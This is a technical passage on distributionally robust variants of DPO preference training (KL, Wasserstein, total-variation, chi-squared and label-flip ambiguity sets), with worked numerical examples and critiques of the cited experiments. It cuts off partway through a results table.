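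Skipping the rescaling altogether can make the gradient too large. The average of exp((ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/τ) is always at least 1, and for the four pairs at τ = 0.5 it is 2.12, so the gradient is more than twice as large as it should be. Sahu and Wells's algorithm for KL weights includes the rescaling as a separate step.

An all-gather combines the losses of different workers, but not those of successive small batches on one worker. Xu and colleagues accumulated gradients over two such batches in their GPT-2 experiments, so weighting all 64 pairs together requires computing all the losses before the first backward pass. The exponentials can also overflow when τ is small. Some of the Llama runs used τ = 0.005, where a loss only 0.45 above the average gives e^90, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Subtracting the largest loss instead of the average avoids the overflow and leaves the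 rescaled weights unchanged.

### The bias from small batches

On average, the worst-case loss over a random batch is no higher than the worst-case loss over the whole dataset, because the objective contains the logarithm of an average and the logarithm is concave.

If the four pairs are the entire dataset and τ = 0.5, the penalized objective τ log Z is 1.12. Its average over all possible batches of two is 0.93, and over batches of one it is 0.75, which is the ordinary DPO loss. Smaller batches also reduce the weight on the hardest pair. It should have 79% of the weight, but with batches of two it gets 46% on average, partly because half of the batches don't contain it. In those batches, the larger weight goes to the harder of the two pairs present.

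This matters most for small groups. If a group supplies 0.1% of the pairs, about 94% of batches of 64 contain none of them, and no choice of τ can increase the weight of an absent pair. Larger batches help. For total variation, Mandal and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n), up to a constant, where n is now the batch size. One could also divide by a running average of Z over past batches, so that an unusually hard batch counts for more than an easy one. KLDPO instead computes its weights from the current batch alone.

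### Gradients through the weights

The weights depend on the losses, which depend on the model. Automatic differentiation will therefore include the model's effect on the weights unless the programmer treats the weights as constants. Xu and colleagues do not specify which they do, and the two choices give very different updates.

The weights can be treated as constants when computing the gradient. Differentiating the penalized objective τ log Z gives exactly Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of pair i. The same holds for a ball of fixed radius if the worst-case weights are unique, because these weights maximize the average loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect.

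If the gradient also flows through the weights, the coefficient of ∇ℓⱼ changes from wⱼ to

wⱼ · (1 + (ℓⱼ − L)/τ), where L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ.

The coefficient is negative for any pair whose loss is below L − τ. In the four-pair batch at τ = 0.5, that threshold is 0.96 and the coefficients are −6%, −7%, −6% and 118%. Training then raises the losses of three of the four pairs, because making the easy pairs harder moves weight away from the hardest pair and so lowers the weighted loss. This has nothing to do with robustness, so an implementation should either detach the weights from the gradient or minimize τ log Z directly.

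### Total variation

Mandal and colleagues fix the radius instead of a temperature. At each step of their robust DPO they find the worst weights q for the batch, subject to ½ Σ |qᵢ − 1/n| ≤ ρ, and then take a gradient step with those weights. They use cvxpy, a general-purpose optimization library, but for total variation sorting the losses is enough. The worst case removes a share ρ of the probability from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the pair with the highest. The dual is

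ρ · max ℓ + min over η of {(1 − ρ)η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]},

where (t)₊ means t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The minimum over η is the contribution of the hardest 1 − ρ of the data, and the first term adds the probability that moved. At ρ = 0.25 the weights on the four pairs are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%.

These weights depend only on the order of the losses. If all four margins are a tenth as large, the weights are still 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, whereas KLDPO's weights at τ = 0.5 are close to uniform. A total-variation method therefore applies its full adjustment to the hardest pair even early in training, when the losses differ very little. The weights can also jump between steps when two pairs swap ranks by loss.

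### Chi-squared

In a Pearson chi-squared ball, the factors rᵢ = nqᵢ by which the weights change have an average (rᵢ − 1)² of at most ρ, so the average of rᵢ² is at most 1 + ρ. For any number η, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

E[rℓ] = η + E[r(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + √(1 + ρ) · √(E[(ℓ − η)₊²]).

The dual is the minimum of the right-hand side over η. The worst-case weights are proportional to (ℓᵢ − η)₊, so they rise linearly with the loss above the threshold η, and any pair below it gets no weight. Sahu and Wells also prove that when the radius is small enough that no pair falls below the threshold, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. Training against a small chi-squared ball therefore penalizes uneven losses.

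Mandal and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, which turns √(1 + ρ) into √(1 + 2ρ). Sahu and Wells use the same factor but mistakenly drop the 1, arriving at √(2ρ). When ρ is below ½, their expression keeps falling as η decreases and has no minimum. Their implementation searches a finite list of candidates for η, so if the code follows the printed formula, it picks the lowest one. Changing the radius within this range then only rescales the gradient and leaves the relative weights of the pairs unchanged.

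Their method is otherwise structured like KLDPO. Each worker gathers all the losses, finds the same η, and uses it to weight its own gradients. With sorting, this takes about n log n operations per batch. They apply the method to REBEL, which fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward using a squared error. KL weights grow even more steeply there than in DPO, because they are exponential in the squared error.

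### Which difference matters most

The table below sets each method so that the hardest of the four pairs gets half of the weight.

| Method | m = 2 | m = 0.5 | m = 0 | m = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, τ = 1.135 (radius 0.15) | 12% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Pearson chi-squared, radius 0.38 | 9% | 18% | 24% | 50% |
| Total variation, radius 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

KL and chi-squared give similar weights here, and only total variation discards the easiest pair. Whether the radius or the temperature τ is fixed matters more when one pair becomes extreme. Suppose the margin of the hardest pair falls from −1.5 to −10. If the radii stay fixed, its weight rises from 50% to about 51% under KL and 52% under chi-squared, and stays at 50% under total variation. If τ stays at 1.135 instead, as it would in KLDPO, the weight rises to 99.9%. The sensitivity in this example comes almost entirely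 from fixing the temperature rather than the radius, although the exponential form of the KL weights is often blamed for it.

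## Training against a Wasserstein ball and choosing the distance between responses

A Wasserstein ball lets the pairs change, so its worst case can include prompts and responses that nobody collected. As with the KL ball, a dual reduces the problem to a search over a single number. But the dual contains the distance between two data points, so using it requires choosing a way to measure how far apart two pieces of text are.

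### An adversary who pays for distance

A hypothetical adversary who wants to raise the average loss can replace each observed pair ẑᵢ with any other pair z, but incurs a penalty of κ · d(z, ẑᵢ)^p, where d is the ground metric and κ ≥ 0 scales the penalty. The adversary's best replacement maximizes the loss minus the penalty, ℓ(z) − κ · d(z, ẑᵢ)^p.

Now take any distribution P in the ball, together with its cheapest transport plan. The average loss under P equals the average of ℓ − κd^p over the plan, plus κ times the average of d^p. The first part cannot exceed what the adversary achieves, and the second is at most κρ^p. This gives an upper bound for every price. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, proved that the best price makes the bound exact:

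max over P with W_p(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ] = min over κ ≥ 0 of {κρ^p + (1/n) Σ sup over z of [ℓ(z) − κ · d(z, ẑᵢ)^p]}.

The loss must not grow faster than d^p, or the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. When a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each observed pair to a single new place, except that one pair may split its probability between two places.

The batch with margins 2, 0.5, 0 and −1.5 shows this. Let p = 1, let reversing a label move a pair by a distance of 1, and forbid all other changes. Reversing a label at margin m raises the loss by m, so the adversary reverses every label whose margin exceeds κ. A radius of 0.25 lets it reverse the pair at margin 2, as in the introduction. A radius of 0.3 also lets it reverse a fifth of the weight of the pair at margin 0.5, which raises the average loss from 1.25 to 1.27. The optimal κ is then 0.5, the rate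 at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius.

### What the ground metric decides

Gao and Kleywegt use photographs to show why a distance between data points is useful. A camera with poor contrast records a greyer version of a true image. They compare the recorded image's histogram of grey levels with those of the true image and a third image that is too dark to make out. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the recorded image that contains the true image also contains the dark one. In Wasserstein distance the true image is closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one, because small changes in grey level are enough to recover the true image.

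Two pieces of text have no obvious distance between them, unlike two grey levels, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified ground cost among the modelling choices that determine whether a transport method succeeds or fails.

Xu and colleagues define WDPO for a metric d but never choose one. Their convergence proof requires only that d is never negative and is zero between a point and itself, plus a coverage condition on the ball. The proof therefore applies both to a distance based on meaning and to one that puts every two different examples 1 apart, which for p = 1 turns the ball into the general total-variation ball. Sahu and Wells require only a pseudometric, which can assign distance zero to two different texts, so the adversary could swap those texts without using any of the ball's radius.

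Training forces a choice. WDPO, as the next part of the section derives, penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, but tokens are integers and have no gradient. Xu and colleagues therefore take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, and measure its Euclidean length. This corresponds to the ground metric

d(z, z′) = √(Σ_t ‖e_t − e′_t‖²),

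where e_t is the embedding of the token at position t and the sum covers the prompt and both responses. The formula compares texts position by position, so it defines no distance between texts of different lengths. It also has no term for the label. Since a label has no gradient, the implemented version of WDPO does not consider reversing one.

### What text the moves correspond to

Most points in embedding space are not the embedding of any token. Suppose a word in a 400-token text has its nearest neighbour at distance 1. Replacing the word with that neighbour moves the text by 1, and so does shifting every token by 0.05, since 0.05 · √400 = 1. Both changes use the same amount of the radius, but the shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text.

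The gradient also misses part of the effect of changing a response. A language model uses each response token twice, first as a target whose probability it computes and then as context for later tokens. Moving a token's embedding changes only the context. If the embedding of "cannot" moves towards that of "can", the model still computes the probability of "cannot" at that position, and only the probabilities of later tokens change. Moving the last token's embedding has no effect because no tokens follow it. The perturbed example is thus the same response with a distorted context, however far the embeddings move.

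### Can a refusal lie close to a compliant answer?

Consider three responses to a request:

- A: "I can help you with that"
- B: "I cannot help you with that"
- C: "Sorry, I am unable to assist"

B and C are both refusals, while A agrees to help. Suppose that each word is one token and that any two different tokens are 1 apart. A and B differ in one position, so their distance is 1. B and C differ in all six, so their distance is √6, or about 2.4. B is therefore closer to the compliant answer than to the other refusal. Real embeddings probably widen this gap, since words that appear in similar contexts, such as "can" and "cannot", tend to have similar vectors.

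In a ball over actual texts, this means the adversary can reverse some preferences with little movement. Exchanging the two responses of a pair has the same effect as reversing its label. The exchange moves the pair by √2 (about 1.4) when B is preferred to A, and by √12 (about 3.5) when C is preferred to A. The adversary therefore needs the least movement to reverse pairs in which one word separates a refusal from an answer. Training against such a ball favors keeping the model's implicit rewards for "can" and "cannot" close together, although safety data are meant to separate them. The gradient used in WDPO avoids this particular problem only because it never changes the targets.

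The table compares this metric with some alternatives.

| Ground cost | From A to B | From B to C | Reversing the label | Finding the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, as in WDPO | 1 | 2.4 | Not considered | Gradient |
| Sentence embeddings | Depends on the encoder | Small if the encoder recognizes paraphrases | Needs a separate cost | Comparing candidate texts |
| Number of words edited | 1 | 6 | Needs a separate cost | Comparing candidate texts |
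| Label flips only | Infinite | Infinite | 1 | A formula |
| Prompt embeddings only | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Gradient ascent |

A sentence embedding represents a whole response as one vector, so responses of different lengths can be compared directly. The distance between A and B depends on how the encoder was trained, and an encoder that groups texts by topic could place them very close together. Edit distance has the same problem, since one edit turns A into B. A label-flip cost avoids it by leaving the text unchanged.

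A distance between whole texts provides no gradient for choosing new words, but the dual does not require one. For each pair, one could write several rewordings, compute their losses and train on whichever version, including the original, has the highest ℓ − κd. If a rewording at distance 0.3 raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.9, the adversary uses it at κ = 1 but not at κ = 2. This method finds only the worst case among the versions compared, and someone must check that the original label still applies to each rewording.

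The transport cost doesn't have to be a metric either. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves the dual for arbitrary transport costs under a measurability condition. A designer could therefore combine a sentence-embedding distance with a very high transport cost for any change from a refusal to a compliant answer.

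Jian and Yang partially test these choices by comparing WDPO with two versions of their method, one that perturbs only prompt embeddings and one that allows only label flips. After they replaced words in the test prompts with synonyms, average preference accuracy on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 83.2% for DPO, 85.1% for WDPO, 84.7% for the prompt version and 84.3% for the label version. When they shifted the preferences instead, the prompt version reached 85.0% and the label version 83.3%. The version designed for a given shift did not protect best against it, so some of the gain may come from regularization that would help under many shifts. The experiment does not compare different distances between responses.

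### From the dual to a gradient penalty

WDPO avoids searching for the worst replacement of each pair by assuming that the moves are small. If pair i moves by δᵢ in embedding space, its loss becomes approximately ℓᵢ + ∇_zℓᵢ · δᵢ, where the gradient is with respect to the data and not the model's parameters. With p = 2, the ball requires the average of ‖δᵢ‖² to be at most ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the adversary does best by moving each pair along its own gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. The worst-case loss is then approximately

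(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ + ρ · √((1/n) Σ ‖∇_zℓᵢ‖²).

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that the error of this approximation becomes negligible relative to the radius as the radius goes to zero. Their theorem requires data that can move anywhere in a continuous space and, for p = 2, a loss whose gradient does not change too abruptly. Xu and colleagues rely on a later version, in which the radius shrinks as 1/√n and the error is of order 1/n. (This formula and the dual they quote both need the p-th root that their definition leaves out.)

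A radius that shrinks as 1/√n suits sampling error, which also falls as the dataset grows. But a difference between annotators and users does not go away when a developer collects more labels from the same annotators. Guarding against it requires a fixed radius, for which the limit theorem gives no guarantee. Gao and colleagues also bound the error at a finite radius by ρ² times a constant that depends on how fast the gradient changes, but this constant is hard to determine for a large language model.

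Discrete text causes a further mismatch. If different texts are at least D apart, the adversary must move a small share of the probability by D or more, rather than move every pair slightly. With p = 2, that share is at most ρ²/D², so the worst-case loss rises at most in proportion to ρ², while the penalty rises in proportion to ρ. For a small enough radius, the penalty overstates how much real changes of text could raise the loss.

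The loss added by label flips is also of order ρ², so a first-order formula can leave it out when the radius is tiny. If a flip has distance 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary reverse 1% of the labels, which adds 0.02 to the average loss on the four pairs. At a radius of 0.5, the adversary can reverse a quarter of the labels and add 0.50, but the gradient penalty does not include this increase.

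### A policy simple enough to calculate

For any differentiable policy, the chain rule gives

‖∇_zℓ‖ = β · σ(−m) · ‖∇_z h‖.

The penalty on a pair thus depends on β, the DPO weight σ(−m), and how sensitive the log-ratio gap h is to changes in the data.

In a log-linear policy, the log-probability of a response is θ · ψ(x, y), up to a term shared by all responses to the prompt, where ψ is a fixed vector of features. If the reference policy has parameters θ_ref, then h = w · u, where w = θ − θ_ref and u is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. If the adversary moves u and we measure distance in feature space, the sensitivity of h is ‖w‖ for every pair.

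Suppose β = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 10, so that moving u by one unit can change the margin by 1. The gradient norms of the four pairs equal their DPO weights, 0.12, 0.38, 0.50 and 0.82, and their root mean square is 0.52. At a radius of ρ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.052 and the average loss rises from 0.749 to 0.801. The exact worst case exceeds this approximation by at most ρ²/8, or 0.00125, because the second derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin never exceeds ¼. The adversary moves the pair at margin −1.5 by 0.16 and the pair at margin 2 by only 0.02.

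With p = 1 the dual has an exact solution. Moving u by one unit raises the loss by less than β‖w‖, so if the multiplier κ is at least β‖w‖, the adversary gains nothing by moving u. If κ is smaller, the adversary can gain without limit by moving u further. The optimal κ is therefore β‖w‖, and the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ρβ‖w‖, as Gao and colleagues prove for linear classifiers with logistic loss. Robust training in this case is ordinary DPO plus a penalty on the distance between the trained parameters and those of the reference policy.

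In the example, this penalty is 0.1, almost twice the value for p = 2, because p = 1 allows more extreme moves. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 0.1% of the probability by 100 units when p = 1, but by only about 3.2 units when p = 2, where the radius limits the squared distance.

For p = 2, training can reduce the penalty by making h less sensitive or by raising the margins. Because σ(−m) is almost zero at high margins, the penalty does little to limit confident predictions. A label-flip cost has the opposite effect, because reversing a label increases the loss most where the margin is largest.

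In a real language model, the result also depends on how the code treats the reference policy. At the first training step, h is zero for every text, so its gradient with respect to the text is also zero. But DPO code commonly computes the reference log-probabilities without tracking gradients, so they act as constants in the penalty, which is then positive from the start. This penalty discourages sensitivity to the input in general, including sensitivity the reference policy already had. Xu and colleagues do not specify which version they use.

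### Replacing the norm by its square

WDPO as Xu and colleagues run it involves another approximation. In distributed training, each worker processes only a few pairs at a time, which makes the root of the average squared norm noisy. It is also too low on average. If each worker has one of the four pairs, the average of the four norms is 0.45 instead of 0.52. Xu and colleagues therefore drop the square root and train on

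ℓᵢ + ρ₀ · ‖∇_zℓᵢ‖²

for each pair, where ρ₀ is a tuning parameter. Squared norms simply add up across workers.

They justify the change by noting that √x ≤ x when x ≥ 1, where x is the mean squared gradient norm, so the new penalty would be an upper bound on the old one. The inequality reverses when x is below 1. In the example, x is 0.27, so with ρ₀ = 0.1 the new penalty is 0.027, about half of the original 0.052.

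At margin 0, x reaches 1 only if the sensitivity of h is at least 2/β, which is 20 for the GPT-2 experiments (β = 0.1) and 200 for the Llama experiments (β = 0.01). A log-ratio gap summed over hundreds of tokens could be that sensitive, but Xu and colleagues report no gradient norms to confirm this.

The squared penalty has a better justification in the dual. For a fixed price κ and small moves, the adversary's net gain on a pair is

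sup over δ of {∇_zℓ · δ − κ‖δ‖²} = ‖∇_zℓ‖² / (4κ).

This is the squared penalty with ρ₀ = 1/(4κ), and it requires no condition on x. In this form, WDPO fixes κ, the weight on distance, instead of the radius, much as KLDPO fixes the temperature. The implied radius is 2ρ₀√x, or 0.104 in the example. If all the gradient norms double during training, the implied radius doubles and the penalty quadruples.

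ρ₀ is therefore hard to compare between models. Xu and colleagues used values from 50 to 100 for GPT-2 and from 0.005 to 0.01 for Llama. If h is equally sensitive in both, the smaller β in the Llama runs reduces the squared norms a hundredfold, which would call for a larger ρ₀, yet the Llama values are at least 5,000 times smaller. Part of the difference may reflect the scale of the embeddings and the length of the responses, since distance has no common unit across embedding layers.

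### The cost of the second gradient

The penalty contains a gradient, so each update has to differentiate twice. The first pass finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. The second differentiates that gradient's squared length with respect to the model's parameters, which requires keeping the first pass's intermediate results in memory. Xu and colleagues list the added computation and training difficulty as a limitation of WDPO.

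There is a way around the double differentiation. With g = ∇_zℓ held constant and a small number ε, the parameter gradient of ‖∇_zℓ‖² is approximately

(2/ε) · [∇_θℓ(z + εg) − ∇_θℓ(z)].

This takes three ordinary gradients: one to find g and two to compare the original embeddings with slightly shifted ones.

### Moving only the prompt

Jian and Yang look for the harmful shift directly. Their ground cost is ½‖e − e′‖² for changing a prompt's embedding from e to e′, and infinite for any change to either response. The adversary then has only the prompt to work with, and for each pair solves

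sup over δ of {ℓ(e + δ, y_w, y_l) − (κ/2)‖δ‖²}.

(Their loss also allows for reversed labels.) They fix κ in advance because optimizing it at every step would take too much computation. Starting from δ = 0, the algorithm takes several gradient ascent steps on this expression, then holds the perturbation constant and updates the model with an ordinary gradient step. Each ascent step requires another pass through the model, but no second derivatives.

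For small perturbations, the gain is ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2κ), with the gradient taken only over the prompt. To first order, the method is therefore WDPO's squared penalty without the response terms. It has an advantage for larger perturbations, where the loss curves and the gradient at the starting point no longer predicts it well. Several ascent steps can follow the curve, though they may stop at a local maximum if κ is too small.

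The algorithm also limits each perturbation to ‖δ‖² ≤ 2ρ, which is stricter than the Wasserstein ball's limit on the average cost. Within the ball, an adversary could leave three of four prompts unchanged and move the fourth twice as far as the algorithm allows. The algorithm therefore may not protect against a shift that strongly affects only a few prompts.

Even if the responses stay fixed, changing the prompt can make the label wrong. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, yet most annotators would prefer a detailed answer to the first and a refusal to the second. An adversary that changed the first prompt into the second would keep the original label and train the model to prefer the detailed answer. A small radius prevents this by keeping the perturbed embedding away from "person", but it also excludes any harmless synonym that lies just as far from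 "process".

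## Allowing only the labels to change

If the ambiguity set keeps every prompt and response fixed and lets only the label change, the problem of an altered text clashing with its label no longer arises. Such a set needs no distance between texts, and its worst case has a short formula.

### Why doubt only the labels?

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues for allowing only the labels to change and proposes a method, DPO-PRO. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so uncertainty about both shrinks as they collect more data. Labels come from people who disagree, contradict themselves and change their minds, or from models that imitate people imperfectly, and more data does not remove that disagreement. Restricting the ambiguity set to labels also avoids some of the excess pessimism of balls over whole examples.

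The argument for collecting more data is stronger for labels than for prompts. Collecting more prompts from the same pool gives a better estimate of what is in that pool, but not of what users will ask next year. With more labels, disagreement among annotators remains but can be measured. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer one response to another, the size of the disagreement is known to within about nine percentage points, and ordinary DPO can represent it with a margin of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. More labels cannot remove the difference between annotators and eventual users, which is probably the best reason for using a set of possible labels.

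### A label that may flip

Since flipping a label raises the DPO loss ℓ(m) by the margin m, a label that flips with probability ε has an expected loss of ℓ(m) + εm. Jian and Yang allow any ε up to a radius ρ. For a positive margin, the worst choice is ε = ρ. For a negative margin it is ε = 0, because the label already contradicts the model and a flip would lower the loss. The worst-case loss is

ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

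For positive m its slope is ρ − σ(−m), which is zero at

m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

This target margin is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05 and 1.39 for ρ = 0.2. From ρ = 0.5 upwards it is zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair. How far the model's probabilities must move to reach the target depends on β. Plain DPO has no target margin for a pair with a single label, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With ρ = 0.05, the target for such a pair is the same as plain DPO would have if 95% of the pair's labels agreed.

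In the batch with margins 2, 0.5, 0 and −1.5, DPO's gradient weights are 0.12, 0.38, 0.50 and 0.82. At ρ = 0.2 they become −0.08, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.82, using the slope for positive margins at m = 0. The first weight is negative, so training lowers that margin, which is above its target. The last pair keeps its full weight, even though it is the most likely of the four to be mislabelled. The penalty limits confidence only on pairs the model ranks the same way as the label, whereas some losses that correct for a known rate of wrong labels also adjust the other pairs.

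Suppose a share f of the labels on some type of pair is wrong, with f below one half. Let m be the margin in favour of the truly better response. Minimizing the average robust loss gives σ(−m) = f + (1 − f)ρ if the right-hand side is at most one half, and m = 0 otherwise. With f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the margin is 0.53, compared with 0.85 for plain DPO. With f = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, it is zero. The robust loss shrinks the margin, but it doesn't recover preferences that the wrong labels have obscured.

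Jian and Yang tested the label-only loss by flipping between 10% and 40% of the training labels for Llama-3.2-1B and measuring accuracy on clean pairs. When they flipped pairs at random, rDPO, which corrects for an assumed error rate, did best, though the label-only loss generally beat plain DPO. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and the label-only loss did best at high ones.

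They also varied the label radius within their full method, which additionally changes prompts and group weights. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, raising the radius from 0 to 0.05 improved Llama-3.2-3B's score from 63.5 to 65.6. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, a radius of 0.005 raised the score from 77.6 to 79.6, but 0.01 brought it back to 77.5 and lowered the score on hard mathematics problems from 20.9 to 19.3.

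### DPO-PRO and soft scores

Jian and Yang's loss treats all labels as equally doubtful. DPO-PRO instead uses a soft score q, the estimated probability that response y₁ is preferred to y₂. We can get q from the average of several annotators' votes, a language model's repeated judgments of the pair, the probabilities the language model assigns to the two possible verdicts, or a reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula.

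For each pair, the ambiguity set contains every probability p with

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

This is a chi-squared ball around q. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at one end of the interval. If the model favours y₁, it is p = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative. If the model favours y₂, the sign is plus and the limit is 1. Writing m for the margin in favour of y₁, the robust loss is, except where p reaches one of those limits,

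q · ℓ(m) + (1 − q) · ℓ(−m) + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|.

The penalty is largest for evenly split preferences and disappears for unanimous ones. The table shows the margin that minimizes the loss on a single pair. In the last column, p can differ from q by up to 0.05, regardless of q. When q = 1, this gives Jian and Yang's loss.

| Score q | DPO with soft labels | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | p within 0.05 of q |
|---|---|---|---|
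| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 2.94 |

At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO has a target margin of zero for every score q between about 0.35 and 0.65, because the interval then includes 0.5. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, q is 0 or 1, so the interval shrinks to a point and the method becomes plain DPO. This happens because, again, chi-squared balls give no probability to a label that nobody chose. Replacing each label 1 with 1 − ε and each 0 with ε restores the penalty, but the penalty then no longer distinguishes clear preferences from contested ones.

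DPO-PRO adds almost no computation to DPO once the scores exist. Each pair has its own worst case, so small batches don't bias the gradient as they do in KLDPO. The paper uses Danskin's theorem, which requires a unique worst case, to justify treating p as a constant in the gradient. But at m = 0 every p in the interval is equally bad, and all margins are zero at the first training step. The proof doesn't cover this case, though it should be harmless because any of those values gives a valid subgradient.

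### What the DPO-PRO experiments found

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 comparisons, to train Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. A reward model supplied the true scores q*. The training scores were

(1 − α) · q* + α · (1 − q*),

with noise levels α of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The table gives the percentage of generated responses that beat the preferred response in the dataset, first according to a reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini.

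| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level on the reward-model measures. Its own table contradicts this at α = 0.3, where both DPO and Dr. DPO do better. GPT-4o-mini prefers DPO-PRO only at α = 0.6. (The appendix gives the formula for Dr. DPO with the sign that favours high losses, as in KLDPO, so it is unclear which method this baseline represents.)

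The result at α = 0.6 needs careful interpretation, because that much noise reverses every preference. A true score of 0.9 becomes 0.42, and all scores end up between 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's target margin is zero throughout this range, so the ideal outcome of training is the reference policy. The method does better here because it avoids learning wrong preferences. The results do not include the model before preference training, so they don't show whether any robust method improved on it.

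A second experiment was based on a maternal health programme in India run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, whose health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week. A language model received an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" and wrote a reward function for allocating the calls. The training data contained 190 instructions and 9,500 pairs of reward functions. GPT-4o-mini produced the soft score for each pair by judging it ten times using simulated outcomes.

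Without added noise, Llama 3 8B trained with plain DPO beat the reward functions in the dataset 55.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. At α = 0.3 the order reversed, with DPO at 45.0%, Dr. DPO at 54.8% and DPO-PRO at 63.9%. In one published example, the models were asked to favour midday calls. The DPO model also rewarded calls from 10:30, while the DPO-PRO model rewarded only those after 12:30.

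Strangely, noise raises DPO-PRO's win rate by almost 29 points. Noise at α = 0.3 squeezes all scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the largest target margin at ρ = 0.1 is 0.22, so the trained model should differ little from the reference policy. GPT-4o-mini also both labelled the data and judged the results. The experiment shows that robust training can change the outcome a great deal, but it is weak evidence that the model learned the intended priorities better.

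### When the model generates its own pairs

DPO-PRO assumes a fixed dataset. In online training, the current model writes new responses, and annotators or a reward model compare them. Errors in the labels can then compound. For example, if the labels favour long answers, the model learns to write longer ones, which are then labelled with the same bias.

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let the preference probability of every possible pair differ by up to ρ from the one behind the training labels. The worst-case loss is the ordinary online loss plus

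ρβ · E|h|,

where the average runs over pairs that the current model generates. Since m = βh, this is the average of ρ|m|. The penalty applies to margins of either sign because the preference probability can move in both directions. Li and colleagues require ρ to be small enough that no probability reaches 0 or 1.

The experiment uses a seven-parameter policy, not a language model, to choose among 12 fixed responses per prompt. The training labels are biased towards a style score whenever it conflicts with the true reward. With a bias of up to 0.075 in probability, robust training lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under the true preferences from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The robust policy had the lower loss once the preferences moved about 23% of the way from the true ones to the worst case, and its worst-case loss was lower in all ten runs.

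But 0.6931 is log 2, the loss of a policy identical to the reference. The average size of h fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust policy had barely moved from the reference. The ordinary policy had also learned little. The experiment confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity to the labels, but it doesn't show that a robust policy can remain useful.

### Rankings of several responses

Some datasets rank four or more responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend label robustness to this case and compare their theory with that of Li and colleagues. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If gᵢ is the implicit reward of the response in place i, the loss of a ranking of K responses is

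Σᵢ log Σ_{j ≥ i} exp(gⱼ − gᵢ).

For K = 2 this is the DPO loss. The ambiguity set lets a share ρ of the probability move from the observed ranking to any others, so the robust loss is

(1 − ρ) · (loss of the observed ranking) + ρ · (largest loss of any ranking).

Of the K! possible rankings, the worst puts the responses in order of increasing implicit reward. If two neighbours have the higher reward first, swapping them changes only one term in the loss, the sum over responses still available after the first of the two. That sum now contains the higher reward instead of the lower, so the loss rises. Each such swap raises the loss until the responses are in order of increasing reward.

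For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, ranked in that order, the loss is 0.72. Reversing the ranking raises the loss by 3, to 3.72, so a radius of 0.05 adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. For two responses, the robust loss is Jian and Yang's formula.

Total variation counts every change to a ranking equally, so reversing the whole ranking uses no more of the radius than swapping two nearly equal responses. Annotators are much more likely to swap neighbouring responses than to rank a whole list backwards. A distance that counts the pairs whose order changes would reflect this better, but sorting might then no longer find the worst case.

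Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses. They corrupted some training rankings by swapping the two closest neighbours or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows Kendall's τ on clean rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal.

| Model and training rankings | DPO | Listwise, ρ = 0 | Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Listwise, ρ = 0.1 |
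|---|---|---|---|---|
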